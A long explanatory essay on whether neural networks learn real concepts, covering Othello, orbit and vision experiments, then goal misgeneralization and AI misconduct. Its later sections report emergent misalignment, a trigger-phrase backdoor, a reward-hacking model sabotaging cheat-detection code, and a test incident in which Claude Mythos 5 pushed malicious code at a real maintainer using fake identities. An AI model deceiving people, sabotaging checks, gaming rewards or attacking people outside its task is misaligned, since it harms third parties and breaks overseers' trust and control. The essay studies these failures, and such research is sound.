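| Training routes | Legal next move | Probe finds the current corner | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart |
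|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The same-state test is strict. One onward route that the network accepts after s but not after t is enough to give the pair a score of zero, even if the probabilities are just above and just below 1%. The scores in the last column also depend partly on the training data. A network trained only on shortest routes should give legal but wasteful moves a low probability, which the test counts as an error. But training on shortest routes can't explain the low same-state scores, because the shortest way onward depends only on the current corner and the destination.

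These scores are more surprising because the probe could usually read the current corner from the networks' activations. The networks mostly stored their location but probably did not consistently use it to give directions.

### The recovered map and the detours

The researchers drew the map implied by a network's directions by generating 6,400 routes and fitting streets to them. Their method kept the real intersections and added a false street only when it could not otherwise explain a route. The map for the best-scoring network, which was trained on random walks, still contained streets labelled northwest that ran east and streets that would need bridges to pass over others.

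Random errors alone could not have produced this map. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map recovered from those routes was much closer to the real one.

They then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen move with another legal one. For the network trained on shortest routes, a 1% chance of a detour at each move cut the share of legal routes from 99% to 69%, and a 10% chance cut it to 8%. The training routes averaged about 40 moves, so a 1% chance per move should produce at least one detour on roughly a third of routes. About the same share failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

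The network trained on random walks did far better. It still produced legal routes 97% of the time when half its moves were replaced at random, and 74% of the time when three-quarters were. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always lead to bad navigation. The other two networks did worse because their training data lacked routes that go the wrong way and recover. KataGo has trouble with rings for a similar reason, since its self-play games rarely contained them.

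### Orbits without gravity

Planetary orbits raise the same question of whether accurate predictions require a grasp of what produces the data, although they don't involve rings or connection. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits.

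The researchers then trained copies of the network further on small new datasets. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, the copies should have used the quantities in Newton's laws (masses, relative positions and relative velocities) to fill the gaps in the new data. Instead, they often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and their predictions often differed when the states were similar.

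A more specific test used the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. After further training on forces from 10,000 solar systems, the researchers searched for a short formula that matched the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them wrong, and three did not include the distance at all. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

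The force test may be unfair in one respect, because a planet's path contains almost no information about the planet's mass. The mass cancels out of the planet's acceleration, and the simulations ignored the pull between planets. Representing mass would therefore have helped the network little. This could explain errors in the size of the force, but not why formulas left out distance, since the network could work out distance from the positions in its input. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which studies the same problem, describes the reason for the failure as still unclear.

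### Othello networks that hold a board

Experiments on the board game Othello gave more favourable results. In the game, a new piece flips any straight line of opposing pieces between it and another piece of the player's colour. Researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. It never received a picture of the board.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that the network nevertheless kept track of the board, and that its predictions depended on this record. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler form of the record, in which the activations show whether each square is empty, belongs to the player about to move or belongs to the opponent. Adding a suitable vector to the activations changes the recorded board, and the network's predictions change accordingly.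 According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later studies support an account in which the network first updates its record of the board and then computes the legal moves from it.

The result holds for other networks too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the layout of the board from all of them, with up to 99% accuracy.

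These experiments refute the general claim that networks trained to predict sequences learn only surface patterns, but the training data matter here too. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on artificially generated games did well and still played nearly perfect games after forced detours. The one trained on championship games usually failed to recognize when different openings led to the same board, and it failed as soon as detours began. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games cover a narrow range of positions.

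Even a good record of the board may serve only one purpose. Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained networks further on new tasks that depended on the board. Earlier training on 20 million games did not improve the transformer's score on either of their two measures of whether it treated positions according to the board. When they trained another kind of network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. The networks tended to group different boards that allowed the same moves.

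This is consistent with the earlier findings, because a network can use its internal board to find legal moves without using it to learn something else. Othello is also easier than Go in one way, because each flipped line is straight and has at most six pieces, while a Go group can wind across the whole board.

### Counting and tracing in images

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are much larger and more general than these networks. In most of them, one network converts the image into a sequence of vectors, and a language model processes these vectors together with the question.

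Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed leading models familiar things with one detail changed, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three, and asked them to count. The models averaged only 17% accuracy across subjects including animals, logos and game boards. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points. The stripes were just as easy to count with the background present, so many of the errors came from what the models had learned about familiar scenes rather than from an inability to count.

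The benchmark *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) removed such expectations by using artificial, maze-like images that differ in topology, meaning properties such as connection and the number of holes. The simplest images are 29 pixels wide. Every question offered the same five answers, two of which were never right, so random guessing scores 20% and always choosing the same one of the other three scores 33.3%.

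None of the seven models, all from 2024 or 2025, scored above 33.3%. Each model also chose its answers in nearly the same proportions whatever the image contained, so the topology of the images had almost no effect on the answers.

Zhou and colleagues also report that stronger reasoning models scored lower, but the evidence for this trend is thin. OpenAI's o3 scored lowest, at 12%, but it strongly favored one of the two answers that were never right. The other differences between models from the same company are small for a test of 300 images. The test also has no human baseline, and a model that cannot make out the individual walls in a tiny image would fail regardless of how well it understood topology.

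*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison with people. The benchmark has 388 visual puzzles of 22 kinds, based partly on books for young children. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model at the time, scored 49.7%. On a 20-question version, Gemini did better than typical three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below six-year-olds.

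| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Metro map | 91.7% | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| Count clusters | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| Count 3D blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |

These figures are rough, because there are only about 18 puzzles of each kind on average. But the tracing errors followed a pattern. In one puzzle, three tangled lines led from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini described the path of one line in words, switched to another line at a crossing and so swapped two of the bins. Chen and colleagues explain that the model has no lasting representation of each curve, so it has to choose which line to follow at every crossing.

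### Written reasoning and code

Written steps helped only a little with these images, although in theory they let a model compute more than a single pass does. Alibaba's largest Qwen3-VL model scored 22.2% on BabyVision in the version that reasons at length before answering, and 19.5% in the version that doesn't. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy on altered objects rose to about 40% with more reasoning, then fell as the reasoning grew longer.

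A winding line is hard to describe precisely in words. If the vectors from the image don't record exactly where the line goes, more sentences about it cannot restore the missing detail. Drawing didn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues asked three image generators to draw the answers to similar puzzles, and none solved a single maze.

Code made a much larger difference. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, published BabyVision scores for several models with and without Python. Tokeys' *Kimi K2.6* reproduces the company's description of its model, including these scores.

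| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.6% | 68.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 80.2% |

The scores for the two Kimi models are Moonshot's own. For the other three models, Moonshot ran only the tests with Python and took the scores without it from official reports, so differences between the tests may account for part of their gains. But Kimi K2.6 gained almost 29 points with the same weights, so code can make a large difference. Kimi K2.5 gained only four points, which suggests that the gain also depends on how well a model uses Python.

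Later in 2026, leading models that could run Python came close to the adult average on this benchmark, closing most of the earlier large gap. *Kimi K3*, which describes a newer Moonshot model, lists scores with Python between 81.2% and 90.5% for five models, including 85.7% for Kimi K3 itself. Without code, the best score in Moonshot's earlier comparison was only 51.6%.

The overall scores don't show how much of the gain came from tracing and counting. Python also lets a model enlarge part of an image or separate its colours, which helps with many other puzzles. But some models can use code to find paths. In an example from Moonshot's K2.5 announcement, published on its product site, Kimi, the model solves a puzzle by writing code that marks the shortest path.

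A model that can do this has the concept of connection in a sense that KataGo's network does not. People wrote KataGo's code for finding connected stones, and its network cannot use that code when judging whether a ring will survive. A language model that writes a search program has to express connection in a general form, and a correct program works on winding paths and large mazes as well as on straight paths and small mazes. The same model may still fail to follow a line in a picture when it answers without code, so it can have the concept when writing a program but not when looking at a picture.

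A model also has to recognize when the concept matters. The goal of a maze puzzle is to find a path, so a search program is an obvious choice, but a Go player gets no signal when a ring becomes important. A model that could write a perfect test for rings might still lose a ring because nothing prompted it to run the test.

### Why a wrong answer is ambiguous

KataGo and the taxi networks receive exact inputs, so poor perception cannot explain their mistakes. A model given an image may fail to detect a gap in a line, misread the question, or rely on what such images usually show, and any of these can produce the same wrong answer as a missing concept.

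Changing one part of the task at a time can separate these causes. If a model fails on a picture of a maze but solves the same maze written out as a grid of symbols, the problem is perception. If it miscounts the stripes on a logo but can count the same stripes on a blank background, expectation is the more likely cause. If its answers change when the options change, the wording may be the cause. A failure that persists through all these changes and gets worse as the path gets longer would be much better evidence that the model cannot trace connections.

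High scores need similar checks. The BabyVision puzzles have been public since January 2026, and Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 training examples of the same kinds, so later models may have been trained on similar puzzles. KataGo learned to beat each known attacker without learning to judge rings in general. New puzzles built to defeat the current models would be a harder test of whether their methods for counting and tracing generalise.

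## Experiments on how goals and values generalize

KataGo was still trying to win in the games where it lost its ring, but it misjudged the position. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The standard example comes from a simple video game.

### The coin and the wall

In the game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters, and is rewarded only for collecting a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

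Let R be 1 when the agent reaches the coin and R′ be 1 when it reaches the right-hand end. On every training level R = R′, so an agent that pursues R′ gets a perfect score, and adding more levels of the same kind would not change that. Which aim the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn, and running right is probably easier to learn than looking for a small object.

A success rate alone can hide the problem. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the researchers moved it. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way to the wall. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. It also ran straight past coins it could have collected.

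More varied training can fix this. Langosco and colleagues found that the more often the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the less often agents ignored it. Even narrow variation can be enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) trained agents with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agents went on to find it wherever it was placed. KataGo's developers had less success when they added rings to its training, perhaps because going to the coin is one simple rule, while rings differ in many ways.

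The repair rules out expressivity as the cause, because similar agents learned to pursue the coin. The agents' behaviour doesn't show which of the other two meanings of "lacks the concept" applies. An agent that runs past a coin may never have learned to recognize coins, or it may recognize them but give them no weight.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as competent pursuit of an unintended goal that gave good results in training but gives bad ones in a new situation. "Competent" excludes ordinary failures, such as an agent falling into lava. In one of their examples, they showed DeepMind's language model Gopher a few worked arithmetic problems in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables. When then given a problem with no variables, Gopher often still asked a needless question, such as what the value of 6 was. The worked problems were consistent with both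 "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first".

### Insecure code and bad advice

In CoinRun, an agent trained on one kind of level learned a goal too narrow for other kinds. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow training can also change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

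The researchers then asked the model open questions that had nothing to do with code. Some of its answers recommended dangerous acts, praised Nazi leaders or argued that AI should rule over humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

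In the control experiments, a model fine-tuned on secure code gave almost no such answers. The same was true of a model fine-tuned on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class on security. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the answers. The apparent intention behind it also mattered, although no example stated that intention.

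In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about half of the selected questions when the phrase was present and to less than 0.1% when it was absent. Anyone who tested the model without knowing the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

A toy model helps explain why these results suggest a broad representation of good and bad conduct. Suppose the tendency to behave badly in subject k is s + cₖ, where s is shared by all subjects and cₖ is specific to subject k. If fine-tuning on insecure code raised only the term for code, answers about politics or boredom would stay the same. They changed, so the training must have raised something like s, which a model with a separate, unrelated rule for each subject would not have.

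Studies of the models' internals support this. OpenAI researchers compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found a feature that was most active on text about morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues extracted a similar direction from the activations of a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing that direction also reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on other kinds of data. Because altering the activations changed the models' behavior, these experiments show that the models use these representations as well as store them.

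The same group tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but behave normally otherwise. This worked only when they added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training changed the model's behavior generally. This general change fitted the examples with a smaller adjustment to the weights than the narrow one, and held up better when they added noise. The general solution was the easy one to find in this case, unlike with parity.

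This evidence counts against the claim that language models have no concept of bad conduct, in any of the three senses. But the shared representation may correspond to the kind of character who would write a text, such as a villain or a careless adviser, rather than to a concept of what harms people. The representation is also easy to shift. The OpenAI researchers restored good behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples, so the model's conduct depends heavily on its most recent training.

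### When cheating spreads to other tasks

The examples of insecure code were artificial, but in November 2025 Anthropic researchers found a similar effect after more realistic training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where such cheating earned a reward. At about the time it learned to cheat, the model also began to do worse on tests for other kinds of misconduct. When the researchers gave it work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

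When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly behaved well elsewhere. This matches Betley's control with the security class. In both cases, what the model generalized from the behaviour depended on what the behaviour meant in context.

The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. The model became well behaved in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when it acted as an agent, using tools over many steps. This is a failure to generalize from one setting to another, as in CoinRun, so a model's answers in conversation may be a poor guide to its actions during a long task.

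### A real attack during a test

The best evidence of such a gap comes from an incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, it instead tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

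According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news report on Anthropic's findings, adds that the instructions had mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed.

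In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as personas created for the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it from targeting them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI by replaying the run in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

They used the fact that long tasks exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. From time to time, a summary of the work so far replaces the full record. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. From each summary they did one of two things:

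- They let the model continue for up to 50 turns and recorded whether it went on with the attack, which included preparing for it.
- They stopped the task and asked the model whether an attack would hurt a real person and whether it was within the rules.

The statements changed Mythos 5's answers but had no detectable effect on its actions. Given about four statements, it said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

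### How much the answers show

This looks like a clear case of a model having a concept that does not guide its actions. Mythos 5 could correctly apply the concept of harm to a real person, so neither expressivity nor learnability explains the attack. But there are two reasons to be cautious about what was present while it worked.

First, a direct question to a capable model can act like an overly powerful probe, bringing up a consideration that the task itself did not. Mythos 5 may have judged the attack harmful only because someone asked. In the replays where models attacked, only 11% to 57% of the written reasoning, depending on the model, mentioned possible harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may have been more like the Go player who gets no signal that a ring has become important.

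The results also depended on the wording of the question. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models and found that six often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

Second, the answers changed during a run. In the 25 replays with all 16 statements, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the work went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated, though it had found no good evidence for this. A correct answer at the start therefore doesn't show that the model would have given the same answer several steps into the attack.

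Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported this conclusion. In 90% of its answers on the question, Mythos 5 cited a file that people commonly add to their projects when they use an AI coding assistant. In 21%, it cited the project's resemblance to the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. It sometimes treated the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, though it was released in 2026.

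Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models, so weak reasoning probably doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was doing a form of motivated reasoning, in which its conclusions depended partly on whether they allowed the task to continue. They suggest that training may have rewarded this, but they had no access to the training data and call their evidence indirect.

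If that is right, the cause resembles the one in CoinRun. Suppose a model practices almost entirely in simulated environments. Treating every target as part of the exercise would then almost always be correct, and "finish the task" would score as well as "finish the task without hurting anyone". The two goals would lead to different behavior only when the task could hurt a real person.

### When a thought about harm comes early

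Anthropic's replays suggest that the concept can change what the model does if it comes up early enough. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run. After the researchers edited its earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people, it began the attack in 13%.

Similar information made almost no difference later in the attack. In replays from the middle of the attack or later, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of cases, and in 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a plan gains a kind of momentum once it has started.

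The two sets of replays are consistent, because AISI made its edits just before the model submitted its code, when the plan was already well advanced. But the edits also differed in content. Anthropic's early edit put the thought about harm into the model's own reasoning, while AISI added facts to a summary and left the model to draw the conclusion. A better test of timing would make the same edit at several points in the run.

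Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and did not treat the model's mistaken belief as an excuse. It said it had not previously seen this kind of deception aimed at real people. Mythos 5 pretended to be human, and its fake accounts would have been deceptive even if its view of the maintainer had been more defensible.

### Other models and other tasks

To find out how common this behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack someone outside the exercise. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target and, for the other runs, the main reason for not trying that appeared in its reasoning.

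| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

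GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for very different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be too difficult, so it might attack if attacks became easier or it became more capable. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for text.

Earlier results were more reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents follow intended goals and found no confirmed sabotage in four models. It used different tasks, so the two results don't conflict. A model can behave well in one kind of agentic work and badly in another, as one would expect if its training did not produce a single rule that covers both.

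Such behaviour can also occur outside hacking exercises. Anthropic describes a case in which a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib rejected code proposed by an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to try to reverse the decision.

Newer Anthropic models appear to behave much better. In Anthropic's replays, models including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, and the table shows a similar improvement. But these models also suspect much more often that their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs in the simulated exercises, and identified the purpose in only 45% even when asked directly. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from better recognition of tests.

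GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite problem, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend taking such attacks seriously as evidence, because Mythos 5 also wrote that its target was simulated when the target was real.

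## What missing concepts imply for goals and values

Several researchers treat the Go attacks as a warning about AI systems in general, including their goals. The argument has four steps:

1. High performance does not show that a network uses the concept a person would use for the same task.
2. A substitute can match that concept in nearly all training cases.
3. People specify aims and values through concepts such as harm, honesty and consent.
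4. Good behaviour in training therefore does not show that a system has learned the intended aim.

KataGo's games support steps 1 and 2, and the CoinRun agents that ran to the wall instead of the coin are a small example of the whole argument. The argument shows only that good behaviour in training doesn't prove a system has the intended aim; the system may still have exactly that aim. Concluding that capable systems will probably behave badly requires two more premises: that the substitute differs from the concept in cases that matter, and that those cases will occur.

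Tseng and colleagues draw the more cautious conclusion that if reliability is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended work. They chose Go partly because it should be one of the easiest places to build a reliable system. The programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and resisting attacks is already part of playing well. The inference depends on Go being an easy case, but Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs may be unusually easy to exploit.

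In July 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-authored the first Go study, told the US Senate that the superhuman performance of such systems "may sometimes be illusory", because they may fail in situations unlike their training data (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, 2023). "Illusory" is too strong for KataGo, whose skill in ordinary games is real, but it is a mistake to assume that this skill extends to every position.

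### One game in a thousand

Suppose a ring decides one game in 1,000, and a network loses all of these games although a player who understood rings would win them. Let q be the share of games that a ring decides, a the win rate in those games and w the win rate in all others. The average win rate is

(1 − q)w + qa.

Lowering a from 1 to 0 reduces the average by q, or 0.1 percentage points. Between two otherwise equal programs, that is less than one Elo point, and it would take about a million games to distinguish from chance.

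One in 1,000 is probably generous, since Wu estimates that such rings are rarer than that in natural games.

Suppose an opponent can bring about a ring in a share s of games. The formula stays the same, with s in place of q. If s is 97%, the network wins at most 3% of its games, however well it plays otherwise. The original attacker won about 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The network's average against ordinary opponents doesn't predict this result, because that average depends on q rather than s.

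Whether a network learns a concept or a substitute for it depends on how often the training data separate the two. Liberties matter in every game of Go, and KataGo still seems to have learned a way of judging groups that fails on rings. Language models get far more practice with harm, honesty and fairness than KataGo got with rings, because most writing about people involves these concepts in some way. But "say what is true" and "say what the reader will believe" lead to the same answer whenever the reader is well informed, so even millions of examples with well-informed readers would not separate them.

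The objection weakens the analogy for language models, because people write a lot about unusual cases. KataGo could learn about rings only from the results of its own games. A language model can read arguments about white lies, or court judgments about whether someone who agreed under pressure really consented. Cases that are rare in life can therefore be common in its training data. This helps less with situations that nobody has faced or imagined.

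### Would any good learner find the right concept?

Alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a more general reason for optimism. According to the hypothesis, the structure of the world makes some ways of summarizing it better than others, so very different learners end up with the same concepts. If this is right, a capable system should learn the concept of a tree, and perhaps that of harm, without being given a definition.

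*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* counts KataGo's failure as evidence against this. Go has simple rules and few concepts, and the post's author had been certain that strong programs would learn liberties and living groups properly. A commenter argued more precisely that a natural concept should act as an attractor, so a learner that comes close to it should end up learning it. KataGo came very close to the concept of liberties but learned something slightly different.

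Other commenters disagreed. One thought that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept, and that training it to resist attacks would bring it closer. Another pointed out that the attack makes sense in terms of living groups and races to capture, when it could have been a series of odd moves with no strategy a person could identify, and that this is why people could learn it. On this view, the attacker, KataGo and human players share most of their concepts.

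Wu answered that both definitions of liberties, as a set of points and as a running count, are simple in their own way and fit nearly all of KataGo's data. Which is more "natural" may therefore depend on the learner.

KataGo is good evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis, that any capable learner finds the right concept whatever its data. It is weaker evidence against a version limited to cases where the data distinguish the concept from close alternatives, because KataGo's original data barely did. The failed repairs challenge that version more, because the network trained on thousands of games in which rings mattered and still learned only some kinds of ring.

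The post also described two possibilities. KataGo might have one or two bugs that more training would remove, or attackers might keep finding new weaknesses however many its developers fixed. The results so far fall between the two. Attackers kept finding weaknesses, but most of the reliable ones involved rings.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it might not be enough to make a system's values safe. "What people approve of" may be as natural a concept as "what is good for people", and it is easier to learn from people's ratings, so a system could converge on it instead of the intended concept.

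Human concepts are not perfect either. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, writes in *David beats Go-liath* that nobody can be sure deep learning systems will extend what they know to new circumstances. Nobody can be sure that people will, either. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave, who worked on both Go studies, discusses the possibility that people have blind spots as strange as KataGo's. Researchers may not have found them because experiments on people are expensive and the brain is hard to inspect.

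This is a good reason not to demand perfection from AI systems, but it doesn't refute the analogy with Go. The Go programs fail in positions that amateurs handle easily. When a system has the same blind spots as people, institutions such as courts and audits already have some experience with its mistakes, but they have none with mistakes that no person would make.

### Optimization in place of an opponent

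Ordinary training can take the place of the attacker. Developers cannot write a formula for a good answer, so they often train a reward model, a network trained on people's choices to predict which of two answers they would prefer. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training reinforces high-scoring answers whether or not they deserve their scores.

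Suppose a reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 correctly but gives its highest score to the remaining one, which is bad. A single random answer is then bad 0.1% of the time. If the system generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the result is bad whenever at least one of the n is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Answers generated | Chance that the chosen answer is bad |
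|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Nobody in this example is trying to produce a bad answer. More selection is enough to turn a rare error into the usual result.

Training has a similar effect by changing the probabilities of answers. Researchers measure the size of the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

K = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, and the sum runs over all answers. If an answer starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, making it certain takes K = log 1,000, or about 6.9.

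In 2023 Gao and colleagues measured how the quality of answers changes as K grows. A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human judges, and they trained other reward models on its preferences. When a system picks the best of n answers, according to the formula in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the gain in true reward is

a√K − bK,

where a and b are positive constants and K grows in proportion to log n. The gain is largest at K = a²/4b². At four times that value it is back to zero, even though the score from the trained reward model may still be rising.

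The same pattern appears when developers train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the problem but helps less each time. KataGo's developers saw something similar when they kept adding new ring positions.

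More data allows more optimization, but only slightly more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit from a simple model in which the true reward of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons between pairs of answers, no method can improve the average reward by more than

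σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Part of the limit depends on data because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant. The comparisons give no information about answers that were not compared, so the system can at best choose the best of the relevant answers that were. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. If every answer is relevant, the limit is about 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by less than 40%.

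Aouad and colleagues then tested the formula on real language models. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on up to 300,000 preferences supplied by a reward model with 70 billion weights. The predicted dependence on data explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the results and did better than the alternatives they tried. They recommend letting K grow in proportion to log(pM), because with slower growth the system misses possible improvements and with faster growth it risks over-optimizing.

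The theory assumes that a comparison between two answers carries no information about a third. But a reward model that had learned the right concept could judge answers unlike any in its data. The close fit is consistent with reward models generalizing poorly, though other processes could produce a similar curve. The experiments also used the gold model's preferences as the truth, so they could not detect any mistakes it shares with the smaller models.

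### When an inexact value is good enough

An inexact value can still be safe. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks answers correctly, so choosing the highest score does no harm. An imperfect reward model makes answers worse only if optimization favours the ones it overrates.

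The same paper also describes a case where optimization did favour them. An automatic search for better prompts found one that raised a model's score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt did this by imitating wording, and the model's precision in identifying defects did not improve.

How exact a value must be depends on how hard the system searches for high scores and whether anyone benefits from its mistakes. If neither pressure is strong, an error that occurs in one case per 1,000 may stay that rare. This is the most serious objection to generalizing from the Go attacks, since an attacker practised against KataGo for about a million games to find its weakness.

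Gleave accepts much of this objection. Gleave's essay distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems that train or check it. A main system with good aims that someone can occasionally trick is not necessarily dangerous. Gleave would even tolerate attackers who could permanently trick AI systems into giving up 10% more in a trade. The greater danger is that the main system exploits its helpers, because that can give it the wrong aims in the first place. The essay gives subjective ratings of this danger for several ways of training or checking a system:

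| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | medium | high | high |
| Using AI to help people judge difficult work | medium | high | high |
| Imitating human examples | medium | low | low to medium |
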